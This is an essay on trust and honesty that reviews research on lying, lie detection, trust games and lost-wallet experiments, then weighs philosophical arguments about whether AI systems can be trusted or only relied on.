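Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), argue that large, complex societies rest more on incentives, checks and institutions than on trust between people. In a small community, concern for reputation may keep someone from breaking an agreement. Elsewhere, business partners can trade without trusting each other because the state enforces their contracts. Employers can monitor their workers, so they give great responsibility to people they do not necessarily trust, and professional societies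 regulate their own members. Cook and colleagues add that distrust is often useful because it moves people to reduce risks and build institutions. America's founders, for example, gave the government checks and balances because they distrusted it.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from commerce. Adam Smith observed that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day is "afraid of losing his character", in a passage quoted in a book review from FEE, a free-market foundation. In the terms of the game, he soon plays another round. *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), a later volume in the same series, describes how medieval Maghribi traders made long-distance trade safe enough to be profitable. Helped by a shared written language, they developed rules for dealing with one another, and a trader who betrayed another was likely to lose status and friends as well as income. A shared background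 alone does not provide this security. The person who cheats an immigrant is often a compatriot whom the immigrant depended on and at first thought trustworthy. *Whom Can We Trust?* attributes cooperation within groups mainly to the norms and penalties that come with membership.

Whether cooperation can do without trust depends partly on how trust is defined. Cook and colleagues use Hardin's definition of trust as encapsulated interest. Woodruff (2008) criticises this definition in *Cooperation Without Trust? and Rationality and the Ideology of Disconnection*. Because the definition limits trust to particular relationships, it excludes most dealings with strangers. By the betrayal test, a customer can trust a pharmacist she has never met, because she would rightly feel betrayed if he knowingly sold her diluted medicine, even though the law also protects her. The security technologist Bruce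 Schneier would call much of her confidence social trust rather than interpersonal trust.

According to *Whom Can We Trust?*, a reliable and neutral state helps trust develop by letting people begin dealing with each other at small risk and insuring them if things go wrong. Protected in this way, people learn who is trustworthy and come to expect honesty. This is a plausible account of how trust develops between a shopkeeper and a new supplier. It is less plausible for a visitor who asks a passer-by for directions, since no court punishes people for giving bad ones.

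### Hearers who check

The rival view requires a check on ordinary talk that takes less effort than going to court. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have such a check in their own minds. Hearers gain from communication when they learn something true, while speakers gain when they produce the effect they want, which may or may not require telling the truth. If hearers believed everything, speakers could exploit them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues infer that the ability to communicate evolved together with mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which assess both the speaker and what the speaker says.

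They compare this with walking through a crowded street. We trust the people around us not to bump into us, but we also keep track of where they are going, usually without noticing, and pay more attention when someone looks careless or aggressive. This kind of vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. The comparison also raises a difficulty for Levine's theory that people believe others until something triggers suspicion, because a hearer seems to need to be paying some attention already to notice the trigger. Levine could reply that people notice a conflict with known facts without looking for one, much as they notice a loud noise. The disagreement would then be about how much background checking people do.

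The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to show that people believe a statement first and check it later. They gave people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When they distracted people during the signal, people tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had a reason to care what a Monishna was. In a similar experiment, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find that people accepted them automatically. This makes Gilbert's result considerably weaker support for Reid.

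Research also counts against Reid's picture of young children. At 16 months, children notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and by two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and who seem kind. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something false. But a child who corrects her father for calling a cat a dog must already have learnt the word from somebody, so these findings limit Reid's principle of credulity without removing the need for it.

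Vigilance against lies works better when hearers ask what the speaker stands to gain and whether the statement fits what they already know than when they judge the speaker's manner. Sperber and colleagues accept that people are poor at detecting lies from manner, even when the liar is three years old. Suppose I believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells me he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so I have to doubt either Lucy or my belief. A lie that fits everything I know will pass this test. The checks may deter liars less by exposing them on the spot than by making them fear that the facts will come out later and damage their reputation. Sperber and colleagues claim only that vigilance is part of why most communication is honest.

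Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, took the argument further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he argued against the idea that people began gullible and slowly grew more suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to where something is, because they live among others whom they have little reason to trust. Humans accept far more information than other apes do, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they can check it, an ability he calls "open vigilance". In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of the book, he says that almost all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail.

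Experiments on news support part of this. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were better at recognising false items as false than true items as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so they leaned towards doubt. But most participants rated headlines in online studies that asked them to judge accuracy, which is very different from listening to a friend. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people may presume honesty in conversation, where it is common, but not in the news.

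Mercier's own experience shows how someone can get past these checks. A respectable-looking man who claimed to be a doctor once told him he had lost his wallet and needed 20 euros for a taxi. Mercier lent him the money and later found that no such doctor existed. He explains that the loan was reasonable if the man was a doctor, and that it is awkward to call someone a fraud to his face. *Book Review*, a post on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, replies that such cases suggest deception is common rather than rare, since every society has conventions that a swindler can use in the same way. The reply is partly right, because people who are hard to persuade of strange ideas can still be easy to cheat with a story that gives them no reason for doubt.

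### What the trusting side replies

Defenders of the presumption of honesty can accept all these mechanisms and ask what makes them work. A court depends on witnesses, clerks and judges. In the game, a receiver who faces a fine of 30 would gain by paying the judge anything less than 30 to let him off. If every judge took the best offer, the fine would deter nobody, and a second court overseeing the first would have the same problem.

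The rival side can answer that officials check one another. A lawyer cross-examines the witness, a higher court reviews the judge, and each has a career to lose. This can work even if no one at the top is beyond suspicion. But it still depends on enough people reporting what they know when they would gain more by staying silent, and on citizens bringing their disputes to court. *Whom Can We Trust?* partly accepts this point. It says that the state's effectiveness depends on its citizens' confidence, and that although some scepticism about government is healthy, deep and widespread distrust can cause cooperation in general to break down.

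Checking also takes money and time, and a more honest population needs to spend less on enforcement. The sender in the game gains only 5 from an honest round, so she would do better not to play than to pay 6 for a guarantee. Suppose she meets each receiver once, and some return 15 because they think they should, while the rest return nothing. If two-thirds return 15, she gets back 10 on average, which is what she sent, and breaks even. If four in five do, she gains 2 on average without any checks, so a perfect guarantee is worth buying only if it costs less than 3.

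Many contracts also leave out what matters most. A client who hires a lawyer, for example, cannot specify in advance how good the defence must be. Samuel Bowles's *The Moral Economy*, according to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor (2016), distinguishes such incomplete contracts from complete ones, which cover everything a buyer needs to know. Complete contracts allow people to trade without trust and can encourage selfishness. Incomplete ones lead the parties to build trust, because regular business depends on cooperation that the contract does not spell out. Enforcement therefore leaves gaps that trust has to fill, but self-interested trade can produce that trust.

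Mercier thinks that people trust too little. In his Aeon essay *The smart move* (2019), he argues that we see clearly what we lose through misplaced trust, but not what we lose through misplaced distrust, such as friends we never make and things we never learn. The sender who never sends anything, for example, avoids every loss but never finds out how many receivers would have paid her back.

### Where the predictions differ

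Much of everyday life fits both views. Both predict that colleagues will usually tell each other the truth, that customers will doubt a car salesman, and that countries with good courts will tend to have trusting citizens. Choosing between them requires cases where their predictions differ.

Levine's view and that of Sperber and colleagues differ on how people treat statements that arouse no particular suspicion. Levine's view implies that hearers will miss most of the lies among these statements, whereas Sperber and colleagues' view implies that people assess the speaker and the content all along, and are slower to accept a claim the more it would matter to them if it were false.

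For whole societies, the question is whether institutions or trust comes first. If institutions produce trust, people should come to expect more honesty from strangers after courts and police improve, and less after they get worse. If institutions depend on trust, the same laws should work worse in a country where few people expect honesty from officials or one another.

The incentive view and the presumption of honesty differ most clearly in their predictions about speakers and receivers who could cheat profitably without anyone finding out. The incentive view, in its pure form, predicts that they will keep the 30, tell the most profitable lie, and become honest only when the chance of detection or the value of future dealings passes a threshold. The presumption of honesty predicts that many will return the money or tell the truth anyway, and that those who lie will often take less than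 they could. A defender of incentives might explain such honesty as a habit carried over from daily life, where people meet again. But such a habit should weaken as people gain experience of dealings in which nobody can identify them, whereas a commitment to honesty should last.

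## What the evidence shows about honesty and trust between people

When people can cheat undetected, they leave no record of whether they did, so researchers have had to ask them or set up such situations themselves.

### How often people lie

For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 students and 70 people from the local community to keep diaries of their lies. The students reported about two a day and the others about one. Other writers then repeated that people tell one or two lies a day, as if most people did.

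In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults in an online survey how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. They defined a lie for respondents as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, large or small. The average was 1.65, similar to the average in the diaries. But 59.9% of respondents reported no lies, and 5.3% reported half of all the lies.

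People who told no lies yesterday have usually told one recently. When Serota and colleagues questioned 225 students, 28.9% reported no lies in the past day, but 92.4% of those who gave full answers had lied within the week. The share of people who report no lies in a day also varies between surveys. In *A Few Prolific Liars*, Serota and Levine (2014) reanalysed a survey of 2,980 British adults. About three-quarters said they told at least one white lie on an average day, and about a fifth said they told at least one big lie. In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, 37.4% of participants reported no lies in the past day, and 11.1% told 59.3% of the lies. It therefore seems more certain that a few people tell a large share of the lies than that most people tell none on a given day.

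A survey of a single day cannot distinguish habitual liars from people having a bad day. Levine, Serota and Tony Docan-Morgan therefore had more than 630 people record their lies every day for three months. According to UAB News (2021), published by Levine's university, about three-quarters of them consistently told zero to two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six. People lied more on some days than on others, but a small group habitually told many lies.

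All these figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. The American students said others had told them 2.79 lies in the past day, but admitted to telling only 2.34 themselves. This comparison is rough, because a lie told to three friends counts once for the speaker and three times for the hearers. The true gap could also be wider, since people can't count the lies that fooled them.

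Some researchers have tested whether people who admit to more lies also cheat more. In a Dutch study that Serota and Levine describe, participants privately rolled a die under a cup and could gain money by misreporting the result. They reported higher rolls than chance would produce, and those who admitted to more lies in daily life tended to report higher rolls (a correlation of 0.39). *From vulnerability to duplicity* reports a much weaker correlation, 0.149, between the big lies people admitted to and their cheating in an anagram task. These results suggest that people who admit to more lies do tend to cheat more. They don't show that people report the right number of lies, because the correlations would be the same if everyone reported only half of them.

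Most conversations offer little to gain from a lie, so low rates of lying can't tell us which of the two views is right. They matter more to the hearer, who needs to know what share of the statements she hears are honest. Serota and colleagues counted lies but not total statements, so they can't give that share directly. But someone who told 1.65 lies in only 50 statements would be honest in about 97% of them.

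### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they believed more than half of the lies.

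Because judges' accuracy differs for truths (61%) and lies (47%), their overall accuracy depends on how many of the messages are honest. A formula Levine developed with Hee Sun Park weights each rate by the share of messages it applies to. Most experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, which gives 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. If 90% of messages are honest, the formula gives 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 59.6%. The judge's skill is the same in both cases, but the second has more honest messages, which she judges more accurately. The results for 100 messages show that this skill is of little use among honest people.

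| Out of 100 messages | 50 honest, 50 lies | 90 honest, 10 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 54 | 59.6 |
| Someone who believes everything is right | 50 | 90 |
| Lies the judge catches | 23.5 | 4.7 |
| Truths the judge calls lies | 19.5 | 35.1 |

When 90 of 100 messages are honest, the judge makes nearly 40 accusations, and about 12% of them are correct. At these rates, judging each message is more accurate than believing everything only if fewer than about 55% are honest.

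The calculation assumes that people's accuracy on truths and on lies stays the same when the proportion of lies changes. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, tested this by varying the proportion in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, as the formula predicts. This pattern appeared among people who took part in the conversation and those who only watched, and among acquaintances as well as strangers. It is evidence against a rival approach, interpersonal deception theory. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to one of that theory's defenders, the theory holds that people are sensitive to whether someone is lying.

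It is less clear that the rates hold outside the laboratory. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* says that accuracy should approach 100% where almost everyone is honest, but at Bond and DePaulo's rates it could never exceed 61%. Accuracy near 100% requires people to believe almost every truth, which they would do if it never occurred to them to doubt it. Experimenters raise that doubt by asking whether someone is lying, so laboratory studies probably understate how readily people believe one another.

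According to Levine, people discover most lies in everyday life afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the lie. This fits the incentive view, on which fear of later exposure helps keep people honest. To find out whether people would be honest anyway, researchers have to remove that fear.

### Strangers who could keep the money

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the trust game to exclude reputation, contracts and punishment. They gave 32 senders and 32 receivers $10 each. Each sender could send any part of her $10 to a receiver. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the receiver chose how much to return. Each pair played once and everyone's choices were anonymous, so if people were purely self-interested, nobody would send anything.

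According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, 30 of the 32 senders sent money, and the average amount was $5.16. Of the 28 receivers who were sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the sender had sent. On average, senders lost about 50 cents.

Berg and colleagues then gave a new group of 28 pairs a summary of what the first group had done. The new receivers returned more, and senders now gained $1.10 on average, even though learning that many earlier receivers had kept the money might have made keeping it seem more acceptable. The difference was only weakly significant, so it is slight evidence that knowing about other people's selfishness does not destroy honesty.

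In later experiments, strangers also sent and returned money, but the amounts depended on the setting. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that people sent less in Africa than in North America. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) cites a large meta-analysis in which senders sent an average of 50% of their money and receivers returned an average of 37% of what they had available. If a receiver has only the tripled money, returning a third of it repays the sender exactly, so returning 37% would give the sender a small profit. In two mobile phone experiments in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, senders sent 29% and 38% of their money and got back 60% and 47% of what they had sent, respectively.

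Fear of punishment cannot easily explain any of this, but sending money is not always a sign of trust. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) notes that in many studies senders lose money on average, which makes sending a poor investment. Some may just want to give. Kovacs and colleagues tested this with 7,236 people in six rich countries, who also played a "dictator game", in which one player decides whether to share money with another who can do nothing in return. The amount people gave in that game predicted what they sent in the trust game better than their expected returns did, although expectations mattered too.

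The amount sent is a poor measure of trust in the sense that includes readiness to feel betrayed, because a sender who is making a gift has no reason to feel betrayed if nothing comes back. The amount returned is better evidence against the pure incentive view, because a receiver in a single anonymous round gains nothing by returning money. Giving in the dictator game was also the best predictor of returns, so part of what looks like honoring the sender's trust may be general kindness, but self-interest doesn't explain kindness to a stranger who can never repay it either.

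### The lost wallets

People who play such games know that they are in an experiment. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), avoided this problem by testing people who did not know. Their assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, theatres, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, an assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. Cohn and colleagues then waited up to 100 days to see who would email the owner.

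People were more likely to return a wallet when they had more to gain by keeping it, contrary to what the incentive view predicts. Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it, and the rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the team also tested wallets containing $94.15. Employees in these countries reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

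Most people did not expect reporting to rise with the amount of money. When Cohn and colleagues offered members of the public a bonus for accurate predictions about the American results, the average prediction was that reporting would fall from 73% without money to 55% with the larger sum. A group of leading academic economists did somewhat better, predicting a fall from 69% to 66%. Only 18% of the members of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted a rise. Most of us seem to overestimate how selfish others are, and people who think that cooperation depends on incentives may be making the same mistake.

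Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences in American states' lost-property laws did not explain why employees were more likely to report a lost wallet if it contained money, so they probably weren't acting out of fear of being accused of theft. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of their money, which shows that employees were not keeping the cash and returning the rest. In surveys, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

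Cohn and colleagues found evidence for two other motives. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which was useful only to the owner. This suggests that they cared about the owner. Survey respondents also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. If so, a larger sum makes keeping the wallet more tempting but also makes it harder for people to think well of themselves afterwards.

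The setting limits how far the result applies. The people tested were employees at a counter who had been asked for help, and Scientific American points out that the study does not show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Failing to email the owner is also an uncertain sign of dishonesty. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one in China by Yang and colleagues with a mixed outcome. They found email rates like the original ones but much more favourable results when they counted the wallets they could recover. Employees who keep a wallet safe until the owner comes back may be honest without ever writing to him. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty* (2025) adds that Chinese participants would rather put their WeChat contact on their belongings than an email address. In a supplement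 to their reply to Yang and colleagues, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn report that 62% of people in a national survey thought it dishonest not to contact the owner, but only 39% of participants in an experiment did.

These objections weaken comparisons between countries, where reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%. They matter much less for comparisons of wallets with and without money in the same country, because people there have the same email habits.

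### When ordinary expectations fail

The trust games and the wallets test whether people act in good faith when they could profit by cheating. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel looked for something people rely on before they can do either. He described his experiments in *A Conception of and Experiments With "Trust" as a Condition of Concerted Stable Actions* (1963) and in later work.

He had students break an ordinary expectation while behaving as if nothing were unusual. A student playing noughts and crosses would put a nought on a line instead of in a box. Another tried to bargain in a shop with fixed prices. When someone mentioned a flat tyre, a student asked, "What do you mean, a flat tire?" and kept asking for explanations. In another exercise, described in Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, students behaved like lodgers in their own homes for 15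 minutes to an hour. They were to be polite and formal, and to speak only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students could not go through with it, and some families were astonished and shocked.

Garfinkel used "trust" to mean people's shared commitment to the basic rules that make an action intelligible. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, contrasts these rules with a rule of courtesy in mixed doubles tennis. In some clubs, a man who hits the ball hard at a female opponent breaks that rule, but everyone knows what he is doing and the game goes on. If someone playing noughts and crosses puts a nought on a line of the grid, however, the other player can no longer tell what game they are playing. To take part in a practice, each person must assume that the others are committed to it and competent at it, and that they assume the same of her. Turowetz and Rawls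 (2021), in *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, describe these "trust conditions" as a minimum of equality and reciprocity without which people cannot make sense of one another.

Watson objects to theories that treat trust as a calculated risk, because people need a shared understanding of what they are doing before they can calculate anything. For example, if a visitor asked a passer-by the way to the market and he kept giving answers like "What do you mean, the market?", she could not begin to wonder whether he was honest. This is a good objection to the idea that incentives fully explain cooperation, because a threatened fine deters only people who understand what a fine is and expect others to treat it as one.

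But the objection doesn't show that people expect honesty, because a swindler also follows the basic rules of conversation. His lies would fail if nobody could understand them. Liars and honest people therefore share what Garfinkel calls trust, and breaking it can bewilder people without betraying them. His experiments were partly teaching exercises, which he later called "tutorials". They show that people depend on expectations they rarely notice, but they don't measure how much cooperation depends on those expectations.

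### Whether belief is a default or a judgement

*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares two accounts of how people judge honesty. Levine's truth-default theory holds that hearers believe what they are told until something triggers suspicion, while the adaptive lie detector account holds that they are always judging from the information they have. On the second account, hearers reason in a roughly Bayesian way. They start from how likely a lie seems in the circumstances and adjust that estimate with each clue, giving more weight to clues that seem more informative. They use the same process whether they conclude that someone is honest or lying.

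Suppose the visitor thinks that 90 of every 100 passers-by give honest directions, and that 20% of honest people and 40% of liars hesitate before answering. Of every 100 passers-by, she would expect 18 honest people and 4 liars to hesitate, so if her passer-by hesitates, she should still be about 82% confident that he is honest. If a friend had warned her that people on this street enjoy misleading tourists, and she expected only 30 of every 100 to be honest, the same hesitation should leave her only about 18% confident.

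Truth-default theory could predict the same behaviour. In the first case the visitor ignores the hesitation, and in the second the friend's warning triggers her suspicion. This is why Levine and Street find that the accounts make many of the same predictions about behaviour, even though they describe very different mental processes. They should differ over weak clues. On the adaptive account, a slight hesitation should lower the visitor's confidence a little, whereas on Levine's theory it should make no difference unless it makes her suspicious.

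The two accounts also seem to differ about places where lies are common. If people judge from the circumstances, as the adaptive account holds, they should sometimes start by disbelieving. Levine says he has never seen this in his own data, and that participants in his first experiment with Steven McCornack still leaned towards belief when the researchers had made them highly suspicious. That favours a default of belief, although a defender of the adaptive account could say that a researcher's warning is weak evidence against a lifetime of mostly honest conversation. The doubt that Pfänder and Altay found about news headlines is not a clear counterexample to Levine's theory, which is about people talking to one another.

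The adaptive account resembles Hume's view in basing belief on what experience and the situation make likely, while Levine's theory keeps Reid's idea that people believe others without first needing a reason. But adults could have learned this default of believing others from experience, so even conclusive evidence for Levine's theory would not show that Reid was right about the default's origin.

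### What this settles between the two views

The evidence counts strongly against the pure form of the incentive view. Many people return money to strangers who can neither reward nor punish them, and they are more likely to return a wallet when they would gain more by keeping it. According to *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*, most people who lie for gain lie only a little, so that they can still seem good. Unlike a simple calculation of payoffs, the presumption of honesty predicts this restraint.

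The same evidence also supports a role for institutions. In Berg and colleagues' game, senders roughly broke even when nothing enforced honesty, which is not enough to make dealing with strangers worthwhile. A small chance that dishonesty would be exposed might be enough to make it so. Lies are also concentrated among a few people, which makes reputation useful, because a hearer can believe most people and still remember who has deceived her. Moderate versions of both views can accept all this and would disagree mainly about which part of cooperation comes first. The wallet study offers only a hint about that. Reporting rates were higher in countries with more inclusive political institutions, but also in countries whose people extend moral rules beyond their own group, and these correlations cannot show what caused what.

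The evidence also does not rule out that such honesty is only a habit carried over from daily life. Berg's players and the employees with the wallets each made one decision, so we cannot tell from their behaviour whether they would have stayed honest after long experience of anonymous dealings.

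## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

We give credit to the employees who reported lost wallets because they could have kept them, but we do not give a lift credit for stopping at the right floor. Many philosophers think the same is true of all machines, including artificial intelligence (AI), so people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Suppose the visitor to a strange city asks an AI assistant on her phone, instead of a passer-by, for directions to the market, and it sends her the wrong way. On this view, she would be as mistaken to feel betrayed by the assistant as by an alarm clock, though she might have a fair complaint against the company that made the assistant.

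Some arguments for this view would apply to any machine that feels nothing, however capable, while others depend on what machines can do at a particular time.

### The argument from motive

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", under which the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objected that the technology is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. He sorted theories of trust into three accounts and applied each to AI. All three require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, think it competent and be vulnerable to its actions. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet these conditions. The accounts differ on why the trustee acts and whether its failure can be a betrayal.

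| Account of trust | What moves the trustee | Can failure be betrayal? | Ryan's conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Anything, as long as the trustor can predict the result | No | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Goodwill towards the trustor | Yes | AI does not qualify, because it feels nothing |
| Normative | A commitment to the trustor | Yes | AI does not qualify, because it cannot be responsible |

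Ryan rejects the rational account because trust can go beyond a forecast from someone's record. Countries sign peace treaties with former enemies whose records are bad. (The example would be better if treaties did not so often provide for inspectors.)

The argument from motive uses the affective account, which says that to trust someone is to expect them to act out of goodwill and to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. A being can be moved only if something matters to it, and Ryan holds that nothing matters to a machine, because it feels neither satisfaction nor suffering. Engineers could make a machine display concern, but it would not feel any.

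He takes the idea of being moved from Karen Jones. Writers on this side often cite her remark that we can trust only things that have wills, but she counted firms and government bodies among such things. She then concluded, in a 1996 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." Her condition therefore excludes the taxi's brakes but not a machine that is an agent. Hatherley denied in 2020 that medical AI is an agent. According to Lancaster University's *configuring ethical ai in healthcare*, he argued that such systems can be reliable but that only beings with agency can have trusting relations. This is plausible for a program that only classifies scans, but harder to maintain for one that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own means, although someone could still doubt that such a program has a will.

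One can also reply that trust does not require goodwill. Hawley's theory does not require it, and Jones herself later gave up the goodwill theory, so this argument rests on a premise that many philosophers of trust reject.

Another reply is that a machine could want things for our sake without feeling anything. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that on a popular philosophical account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel anything about the marker. In this sense, an artificial agent could want the visitor to reach the market. It might even have fewer competing selfish desires, since it would take no pleasure in satisfying them. This weakens the argument that a machine that feels nothing cannot be acting for the visitor's good, though it does not show that any present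 machine has such desires.

### The argument from responsibility

The normative account supports a separate argument about betrayal. Betraying someone wrongs them, and only someone who can be responsible for their actions can wrong anybody. If a machine cannot be responsible, it cannot betray us, even when it fails us. Ryan adds that a trustee must be able to judge when breaking trust is right. He imagines being asked to keep a friend's secret, then learning that the friend has a kidnapped politician in his basement. A good trustee would call the police and could explain why.

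He tests the argument on a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanlike robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital urgently, so he orders the robot to run a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its software left it unable to do anything else.

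The story is weaker support than it seems. A human chauffeur who refused to drive through a red light might not be betraying anyone either, although he is capable of betrayal. A better example is a chauffeur who stops on the way to the hospital at a petrol station that pays him a commission. The couple would rightly feel betrayed by a human chauffeur, but if the chauffeur were a robot, they would probably want to know who had programmed it to stop there. This supports Ryan's conclusion, at least for a machine that merely carries out its maker's plan.

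Responsibility is harder to assign when machines learn. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that it can be unfair to blame the makers of such machines, because nobody has enough control over what the machines do. If we cannot blame the machine either, nobody is responsible. Ryan answers that makers choose to release their products and must make sure they are safe, as any manufacturer must. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision system caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by saying the car had decided on its own. He accepts that holding companies responsible may make them more cautious, and thinks it should.

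This is a good answer about who should pay for the damage, but it does not explain why the machine itself could never be responsible. The machine's inability to do otherwise does not explain it either, because some philosophers think that everything people do has causes that leave them no alternative, and still hold people responsible.

### The argument from sentience

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers the explanation that responsibility requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind about philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to human beings and behave like them but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak, break promises and insult people just as we do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, and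 that algorithms resemble it in lacking sentience.

Véliz argues that a moral agent has to act for moral reasons, and that a reason is something that matters to the agent. A robot might offer to carry a woman's shopping, but her aching arms could not be its reason, because it has no idea what aching arms are like. It is only following an instruction. People, she says, consult an "internal moral lab". When they think of hurting someone, they remember pain and flinch. A machine that felt nothing could store a list of values and weight them, but it would not value anything.

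Véliz's examples of real algorithms are less persuasive than they were in 2021. One is a program that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on ads for payday loans. The program cannot wonder whether this is wrong, or leave for a more ethical job. But AI assistants now refuse some requests on moral grounds, and sometimes change an answer when a user gives them a good argument. Véliz could call this imitation, but as the imitation improves, her argument has to depend more on the absence of feeling alone.

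To test that, suppose a neighbour, Nora, has kept every promise for twenty years. She can explain why breaking promises is wrong, and when she is late she apologises and makes up for it. Then we learn that she has never felt anything. We cannot tell from her record whether we trusted her or only relied on her, since a good clock may have a perfect record too. It is more useful to ask what would follow if she broke a promise. Suppose Tom gives her his late mother's ring to look after while he is abroad, and she sells it to pay for a new roof. She knows what the ring means to him and that she is breaking her word, and she hides the sale.

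Tom will feel betrayed. Véliz seems committed to saying that this feeling becomes a mistake when he learns that Nora feels nothing, although she lists betrayal among the things a moral zombie could do, presumably meaning only the outward behaviour. Tom would certainly have to give up the belief that Nora was ever fond of him. He might also see no point in punishing her, since losing her freedom or her friends would not hurt. But he is complaining about a promise that Nora made, understood and broke for gain.

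Semler describes a similar zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason why its ignorance of what harm feels like should excuse it. Véliz would answer that a creature that has never suffered does not really understand what it has done. She requires experience of some pain, though not of every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

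Semler doubts that a little experience could make so much difference, since ordinary sadness does not teach a person what depression is like. People know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they cannot imagine its pain. Semler argues that they need only know that it suffers and that suffering is bad, and that a being without feelings could know both. But these people have all felt pain themselves and may have learnt from it why suffering is bad, so the example is not decisive. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, and claims mainly to have shifted the burden of proof to the other side.

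Véliz also doubts that anyone could build a machine as morally capable as Nora. She argues that programmers can only give a machine substitutes for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry. That rule would stop the machine from vaccinating children. Programmers could add an exception for vaccination, but new cases would keep arising. This is a problem for machines that follow fixed rules, but, as Semler says of a similar argument, it concerns how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

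Psychopaths pose a further difficulty. Véliz mentions them to show that intelligence does not guarantee morality, since they can report what others think is wrong but feel no guilt about doing it. She accepts that they are not full moral agents. If only full moral agents can betray us, a woman whose psychopathic husband secretly spends her savings and lies about it for years has not been betrayed. Almost everyone would say she has. Betrayal therefore seems to require less than full moral agency, perhaps only the ability to understand and keep a commitment.

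The argument from sentience is strongest against trusting a machine's affection, because something that feels nothing cannot be fond of anyone. It is weaker against trusting a machine to keep its word, if the machine understands promises as well as Nora does. Semler does not claim that existing systems understand promises that well, and denies that simple chatbots are moral agents.

### Trust as a signal

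In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al (2023) starts with what trust does for people rather than what goes on inside the trustee. We depend on others for many of the things we want, which makes us vulnerable. Trusting people reduces that risk because it lets them know we are counting on them, and a trustworthy person treats this as an extra reason to do what we need. A friend may keep a secret partly because we trusted her with it.

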